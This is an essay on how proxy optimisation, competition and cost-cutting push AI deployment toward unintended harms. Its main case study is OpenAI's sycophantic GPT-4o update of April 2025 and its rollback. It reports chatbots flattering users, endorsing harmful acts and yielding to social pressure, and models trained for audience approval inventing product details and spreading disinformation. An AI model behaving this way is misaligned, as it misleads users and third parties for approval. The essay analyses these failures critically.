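# How optimisation, competition and cost-cutting can push AI deployment toward outcomes its operators did not choose

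## How harm can arise that no one decided on

Companies and public agencies deploy AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a competitor. Such a decision can make sense for the organisation that takes it and still contribute to a result that the organisation, its rivals and the public would all rather have avoided. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) class many such results as systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into an economy or a political system. They separate these from misuse, where someone means to do harm, and from misalignment, where an AI system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, though they acknowledge that the categories overlap. In a systemic risk, no single actor intended the harm, and responsibility spreads across so many people that the usual ways of holding someone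 to account work badly.

The idea that harm can arise without anyone deciding on it is much older than AI. Economists and sociologists developed it by studying pastures, rivers and armies, and they supplied most of the vocabulary. A newer term, "operator", means the firm or agency that decides to build, deploy or run an AI system.

### Proxies, external costs and selection

Much of what an operator wants is hard to measure, so the operator uses a proxy, something measurable such as clicks or approval, in place of the real goal. Schools use exam marks in this way. A teacher who explains algebra better raises both the marks and what the pupils know. Once the easy gains have gone, the school can still raise marks by drilling past papers and dropping whatever the exam leaves out, but the education gets worse. Proxy optimisation means improving a proxy score until improvements in the score no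 longer bring improvements in the real goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which optimising a metric can help to improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation does no good or does harm.

This is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to the blog post *Goodharts law or duck shoving* (2025), central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply, commercial banks responded with new instruments that the official measure did not count, and the measure became useless for policy.

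FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* attributes the best-known version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who applied it to examinations in 1997. Goodhart's own remark was slightly different. He is unlikely to have opposed targets in general, since, as the essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out, he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. His remark was about a correlation that held while nobody put pressure on it. The question for an operator is therefore whether people, or a system in training, can raise the number without delivering what it stands for.

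An operator can also get exactly what it wants while its decision harms other people. Such harm is called an external cost. *The Technological Society* (1954), a study of modern efficiency by the French law professor Jacques Ellul, gives the example of garbage-disposal units. Households fit them to their sinks because they make housework easier, but the waste ends up in the rivers. Bacteria need a great deal of oxygen to break it down, and somebody has to find a new way to make the water fit to drink. Each household weighed the convenience against its own contribution to the pollution, which was close to nothing, so the harm arose without any metric misleading anyone.

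Competition also creates selection pressure, a tendency to keep the practices that win and remove those that do not, whatever anyone intends. Suppose one of several small grocers on a street starts staying open until midnight and draws away some of the others' late customers. Some owners copy it, others sell to people who will, and after a few years every shop on the street opens late. This can happen even if all the grocers dislike the hours and total sales have hardly changed.

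Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses a similar process to explain why John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour working week failed. Productivity per hour has since risen about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice the hours Keynes forecast. Dasdan argues that a firm which turned its gains into shorter hours would lose ground to a rival which turned them into more output. Dasdan wrote this preliminary paper with AI assistance, and the history it cites is less bleak than its thesis. Annual working hours in industrialised economies fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 by 2000, although the decline has largely stalled since the 1970s. Alesina and colleagues, whom Dasdan also cites, attribute most of the gap between European and American hours to labour regulation that unions had campaigned for, so law has partly offset the competitive pressure against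 shorter hours.

### Two games that look alike from outside

How hard it is to stop depends on what happens to the party that stops. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two simple models of this. Both can lead to a collective-action problem, where each party does what is best for itself and all are worse off than if they had acted together.

Take two firms, A and B. Each can hold back (by testing a product longer, say) or press ahead. The numbers below are payoffs, A's first, and more is better. In the prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

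| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A presses ahead | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back too and 3 by pressing ahead. If B presses ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing ahead. Pressing ahead is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B is in the same position, so both firms press ahead and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by holding back.

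The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here the 2 and the 3 change places:

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A presses ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B will, and to press ahead if B will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A on average, and pressing ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better for A only when p is above one half. A firm can want both firms to hold back and still press ahead because it thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will hold back.

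The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise from B changes nothing, because A gains by pressing ahead even when it is sure B will hold back. Restraint has to be enforced, and a penalty of more than 1 for pressing ahead would make holding back the better choice in both columns. In a stag hunt, each firm needs assurance that the other will hold back, and an inspection scheme that both trust may be enough to raise p above one half without any penalty.

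If two firms both press ahead, they earn 1 each in either game, so this bad outcome doesn't show which game they are in. Unilateral restraint, meaning slowing down or spending more on safety without any assurance that rivals will do the same, earns 0 in both tables against a rival that presses ahead.

A prisoner's dilemma gets worse with more players, because each one's restraint does less good while the temptation to defect stays the same. Repeated play can help, since players can punish a defector in the next round, but Dasdan notes that the theorems behind this hope assume patient players, an endless series of rounds and actions that everyone can observe. Understanding the dilemma does not remove it, because people who see the collective harm still gain by adding to it.

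Dasdan reduces the literature to five conditions for a "structural tragedy": several independent actors, a choice that harms others, a dominant strategy to make that choice, a better result for all if nobody made it, and serious obstacles to enforcement. The list is useful but too strict to define the whole problem. His own cases include bank runs, which fit the stag hunt better, because a depositor who expects the others to leave their money in the bank has little reason to withdraw. Mistrust can therefore lead to harm that nobody wants, even without a dominant strategy.

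### From the pasture to technological determinism

Ellul used "technique" to mean "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field, from factory work to propaganda, and he argued that it left people with nothing to choose. In his account, anyone who declines the efficient method loses to competitors who use it, so the only way to win is to submit to it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton summed up the thesis in a foreword to Ellul's book: "no one wills it or arranges that it be so".

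This is selection pressure under another name, and Ellul's evidence for it is mixed. He reports that companies bought patents on new machines and never used the machines, and that some bought working machines to destroy them, as at England's largest glass factory in 1933. He took such cases as a sign that technique would crush capitalism, which it has not done. A simpler reading is that a firm with enough control over its market can reject an efficient method, so selection weakens as competition does. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Ellul's early critics included the editor Gerard Piel, who found the notion of technique too broad, and the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong, who agreed with much of the argument but objected that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

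Economics offers one explanation of how a group can harm itself without anyone intending to. Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why rational people contribute too little to a benefit that a whole group shares. Each person enjoys the benefit whether or not he contributes, and his own contribution barely changes it. Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) applied related reasoning to a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds, which Hardin sets at nearly +1. The damage from overgrazing is also about 1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. Each herdsman therefore adds an animal. With these figures the group would roughly break even, so it ends up worse off only if the damage is larger than the gain. If there are ten herdsmen and each added animal does 2 of damage, shared equally, each herdsman gains 1 from adding an animal and loses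 only 0.2 from the damage it does. But once all ten have added one, each has lost 2 and is worse off by 1 overall.

In Hardin's account, pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Each polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up. Air and rivers can't be fenced off like a pasture, so he turned to laws and taxes, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with the parking meter as a mild example. The article opens with the nuclear arms race, where Hardin repeats the conclusion of two writers on that subject that it had "no technical solution".

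Hardin's later entry for Econlib, an online economics reference, adds competition to the argument. A herdsman who doesn't hold back gains on those who do, and when they notice that they are losing out, some of them stop holding back. The entry also limits the claim of inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged" commons.

In the best-known reply to Hardin, Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that many communities govern shared resources well. They tend to succeed where the group is small, the boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another, and penalties start light and grow heavier. Her work also showed that many commons lack these features. Her evidence refutes Hardin's conclusion that shared use must end in ruin, but not his calculation that each user gains by taking more.

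Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, applied the economists' mechanism to Ellul's question. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society as it does. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss others' claims, but Dafoe defended a version he called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition limits which technologies and institutions survive. A state may arm and organise itself as it chooses, but if most arrangements lose wars or markets, few remain in the long run. In a recent example from Dasdan, Russia and Ukraine both went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But selection is harshest in war, and a company that loses a tenth of its customers has more room to refuse a technology than an army at the front does.

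Constructivists instead study how people shape technology. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* illustrates their reply by noting that companies develop drugs because people want treatments, and that people do not fall ill because the drugs exist. Dafoe argued that both camps can be right at different scales. Up close, engineers, customers and regulators plainly make choices, but over many decades and many countries, competition may eliminate most of what they chose. The close-up view applies to a single deployment of an AI system, because somebody at the operator approved it.

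### What "not chosen" can mean

A harm can be unforeseen by anyone at the operator, perhaps because it appeared only after many firms had acted alike. It can also be foreseen but unintended, when people at the operator expected it, did not want it, and failed to find a way to avoid it. Or the operator can have foreseen the harm, weighed it against the profit and accepted it. Grey and Segerie describe both threats that no single actor intended and companies that accept known risks when profits are at stake. Outsiders can find these cases hard to tell apart, and an operator that knowingly accepted a harm has reason to claim it was unforeseen.

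"No one chose it" can therefore serve as an excuse. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats determinism as a habit of mind that hinders democratic control over technology. People who believe a development is inevitable do not try to steer it. Ellul himself rejected the charge of fatalism. In a 1964 foreword, he wrote that things would go as he described if people abdicated their responsibilities, but that his forecast would prove wrong if enough people were determined to resist.

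The prisoner's dilemma offers a partial test of a firm's excuse that competition left it no choice. In a true prisoner's dilemma, every player prefers restraint by all to restraint by none, so the firm should welcome a rule that binds it and its rivals equally. If it opposes such a rule, it may distrust the regulator, or it may prefer the current situation.

Four questions help to sort one case from another:

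- What earned a reward? If the answer is a score, proxy optimisation may be at work.
- Who bore the cost? The more of it fell on outsiders, the less reason the operator had to stop.
- What would one operator have lost by abstaining alone? A large loss is a sign of strong selection pressure. A small one means that the operator had a real choice.
- What did the operators know, and when? The answer separates an accident from a harm that they had seen coming, and from one that they had decided to accept.

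## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Complaints began almost at once. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times report that when one user jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential". OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

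Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to praise, agree with or validate users when neither the facts nor their conduct justify it. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company considered this a safety problem because many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for personal advice.

### How users' approval became a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on sample answers, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, which may include separate scores for whether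 the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and these weights determine which answer is rated higher when each scores better on different signals.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also press thumbs-up because an answer pleased them.

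OpenAI believes the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not disclose its weights, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the older signals score a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the older signals have the rest, the candid answer's total score is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. Once w exceeds 0.375, training favours the flattering answer, even though the older signals score both answers as before.

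OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain the problem more simply, saying that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

Users' taste for praise probably does not fully explain why chatbots are sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies that developers had published from each stage of training. Copies trained on sample answers, but not yet on preferences between answers, scored at least 92% as high as the copies from the next stage. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Because developers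 choose the sample answers, Yang and colleagues assign more of the responsibility to developers and less to users.

Their result doesn't refute OpenAI's account, which concerns a sudden change between two versions of one model. Also, larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the study's sample answers, so people's preferences may have influenced the result through those answers. A more direct test is to train a model to win an audience's approval, as El and Zou did in the experiment covered in the next section.

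### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI tested new versions in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. None of these evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm that a malicious user might do, so a flattering answer to a well-meaning user was unlikely to fail them.

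OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and how people used the chatbot. But the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more of it, and a test of their approval then shows that the model has become more popular, whether or not it has become more useful.

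According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. Four unnamed employees said that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. If so, users' approval shaped the update twice, first in training and then in the choice between candidates, and by Goodhart's law we would expect so much pressure on one proxy to cause trouble.

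Experienced staff also talked to each candidate before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. An unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH felt off. Three unnamed employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the sycophancy before the launch, and the people who made the decision could have known about it.

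Neither account disputes that OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, even though some testers were uneasy. OpenAI later described this as the wrong decision.

### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

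That earlier version was an update from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some of it.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so few of these cases can be due to it alone, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. But the cases show which users were exposed to the risk while OpenAI was learning how to measure it.

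In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account of 2 May added several commitments:

- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good.
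- It would test for sycophancy before each launch and give more weight to the impressions of its expert testers.
- It would let volunteers try some updates early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These measures address the failure OpenAI had identified. All were voluntary changes to its own procedures, and they did not remove the commercial reasons for wanting an agreeable chatbot.

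### Why flattery pays

The episode matters more because the problem extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

That average covers three kinds of prompt. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, since the paper's chart shows it as a difference from the human rate, which would put the models at about 87%. The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose only posts where the community had answered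 yes, so the human rate was zero, but the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The third set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

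Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with analysis plans recorded in advance, on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

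The table gives the effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one.

| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, human or AI as supposed author (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still present. Neither the tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to the effects. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

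The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies for approval. Part of each gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them less so. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after they read a reply or finished a chat, not whether they later made peace.

Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher, reported 6 to 9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trains on ratings or return visits will therefore tend to get a more flattering model, even if nobody there wants one. Its rivals can collect the same ratings from similar people, so they face the same incentive, and a company that makes its chatbot more critical risks losing users to the others. Flattery also harms people who can't rate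 the chatbot, such as a friend who never gets an apology because the chatbot advised against it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they suggest that regulators require an audit of a model's behaviour before release. Their evidence for the users' preference is strong, but their evidence on how much business a candid chatbot would lose is weaker, because nobody in the experiments had to choose between rival products and participants who said they would return might not have done so.

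### How much was competition?

The April launch seems to have resulted mostly from poor measurement followed by a poor decision. OpenAI chose the reward signal, the tests and the date. It would probably have lost little by keeping the old version for a few more weeks, since returning to it did no visible harm to ChatGPT's growth. Weekly users rose from 500 million at the time of the rollback to 700 million by August.

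Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so competition did not prevent a company from checking for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally for some time before the update. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

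But commercial pressure had influenced what OpenAI measured. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot in early 2023, and that this was controversial among staff who cared more about research. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important yardstick. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended it by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people also return to a product that flatters them, and it is impossible to tell from the share of returning users which reason brought them back.

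A better test of competition came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the protest that followed, in which some people complained about disrupted work and others felt they had lost a companion. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring the old model back, and OpenAI made it available to paying customers.

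In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The Times attributes its account of the message to four unnamed employees with access to the company's Slack.

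If their account is accurate, people at OpenAI believed that they were losing users because the product was less flattering, at a time when rivals were strong. This is the best evidence of competitive pressure in this case, but the message came six months after the flattering update, so it cannot explain that update. A target for daily users also doesn't prove that OpenAI decided to make ChatGPT more sycophantic again.

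In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Users protested again, sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman. Some tried to build their own copies through the API, the interface that gives programmers access to a model.

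OpenAI went ahead anyway, which suggests that a company can disappoint its most attached users when there are few of them. The share of users who liked the model was probably higher than 0.1%, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers, who had to select it. Although OpenAI refused to keep the model, it supplied some of what people had liked about it by using their feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and by giving users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

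### Flattery in the models of 2026

When the paper by Cheng and colleagues appeared in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, as ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reported. They had made progress on the more obvious forms. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues that scored the intensity of overt praise in long conversations. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. Older tests, such as those that check whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, now find very little sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on ethical reasoning in language models, 22 of 24 results on such tests were 0%, so the tests can no longer distinguish between recent models.

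Klem and Peters looked for subtler forms of sycophancy. They gave four chatbots 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had blamed, and checked whether the replies validated the author, softened the criticism or accepted the author's version of events. They also presented 1,000 quarrels from both sides to see whether a model would clear both parties of blame. They ran these tests through the companies' consumer apps and again through the API. The percentages are the share of sycophantic responses across all four measures.

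| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

For three of the four, people who use the ordinary app get more sycophancy than programmers who use the API. Most studies of sycophancy use the API, so they may underestimate how much the public gets. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may add instructions to their apps that ask for a warmer manner, and they cite research in which training for warmth increased sycophancy. They could not identify the cause in their own study.

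The totals also include some replies that are merely polite, and gentle criticism can be good advice. Telling both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault is harder to defend. A single score for each model would hide how much this behaviour differs between the app and the API. ChatGPT did it 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, while DeepSeek did it in 43.0% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the API.

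Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models and gives average scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where a higher score means more sycophancy. Anthropic has reported an improvement from Claude Opus 5, which averaged 1.77 on the company's scale from 1 to 10, to Opus 5.5, which averaged 1.60, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). But this was Anthropic's automated audit of its own products, and it covers unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology, which is easier to spot than a failure to challenge the user's story.

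Pressure from the user can still make advice much worse. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested models on questions about dementia care, with five levels of social pressure to approve of a plan, and scored the replies from 0 to 7 against a set of quality criteria. GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 at the lowest level of pressure to 4.0 at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 5.2 to 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5.4 to 1.6, and Mistral Large from 6.0 to 0.2. Under the strongest pressure, Mistral Large mostly helped carry out the plan without mentioning the risks of deception or any honest alternative.

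## An experiment in training models to win audiences

OpenAI's April update changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from rewarding users' approval. In an experiment reported in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed only the reward, training two small language models to write messages that an audience would choose. The models became better at winning approval, and in most comparisons they also became more deceptive or inflammatory. The title comes from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the ancient god's name for races to the bottom that trap everyone who takes part (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

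### How the models learned to please

In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to attract likes. El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and tested them on another 1,024.

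The models were Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they are small compared with commercial chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the audience of 20 fictional people. Each person read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two pitches for the same product and the audience votes. Training discards the losing pitch and makes the model more likely to produce the winning one. Text feedback adds the audience's comments. The model also learns to predict what each of the 20 audience members thought of the two pitches, and it may learn from the comments why a pitch won.

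Neither method checks whether the winning pitch is true. For example, the description of a case for a Garmin watch did not mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch left out the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described the case as silicone. Each training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so almost any company could afford to do the same.

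### Small gains and uneven harms

The audience chose between each trained model and its untrained version. A 50% win rate for the trained model would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
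| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The next table gives the share of messages it flagged, averaged over three rounds of checking, with the change relative to the untrained model in brackets.

| Harm | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
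| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
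| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The most striking increase, 188.6% in disinformation, took Qwen from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49, so more than 95% of its posts still passed. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three or four more flagged pitches in 1,024.

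Llama's social media posts are the clearest exception. The number containing disinformation fell under both methods, from about 80 to 57 after text feedback, even though the audience liked the new posts better. Llama had started with almost five times Qwen's rate of disinformation, and after training the two models had similar rates. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain, because they became more misleading while winning almost no extra customers.

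The paper's abstract makes the pattern look more consistent than it is by combining results from different models and training methods. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain followed rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise followed text feedback. For elections, the abstract reports Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method. The abstract also gives the gains in percentage points above an even split and the harms as relative increases, which makes the harms look larger by comparison.

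### The judge and the audience

GPT-4o used crude definitions of harm. It counted a message as disinformation if any number in it was missing from the source. This rule caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the model writing the post had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without a number. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou justify counting such language as a harm by saying that it oversimplifies and divides, but many human politicians use it, and the untrained models used it in about a quarter of their speeches.

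When people labelled 100 of the messages, they agreed with GPT-4o on 88. Agreement was weakest on unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases people found. Twenty messages for each kind of harm is a small sample, especially since some of the changes studied involve only a few messages in a thousand.

The simulated audience raises more serious doubts. The two example biographies in El and Zou's appendix belong to film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Audience members saw only the two messages when they chose, so they could not catch an invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things about the world and may punish fabrication. Simulated readers are also easier to please. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites research in which simulated customers voiced half as much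 resistance as real people who had declined to buy. It also cites work in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline.

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The gains were about as large as with the first audience, or larger. Misrepresentation and populism rose again in every comparison, but the results for the other harms were weaker. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Harm increased in 13 of the 20 comparisons, down from 18 with the first audience.

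They also tested one of the trained models on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback, and chose the one more likely to make them buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than their p-value implies.

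This test measured only the gain. At the rate GPT-4o had measured, one or two of the 49 new pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so participants must have preferred most of the others for another reason, such as livelier writing. Misrepresentations accompanied the improvement, but there is little sign that they caused much of it. If they didn't, a company could remove them and keep most of its extra sales.

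### Optimisation without a rival

No firms compete in El and Zou's experiment, although they present their results as an effect of market competition. Both messages in each training round come from the same model and promote the same product. In the election task, the audience is told that two candidates are running, but both speeches support the same one. A company does much the same when it tests two versions of its own advertisement, and a monopolist that trained a model this way could get the same result. The experiment therefore mainly tests proxy optimisation, with the audience's choice as the proxy.

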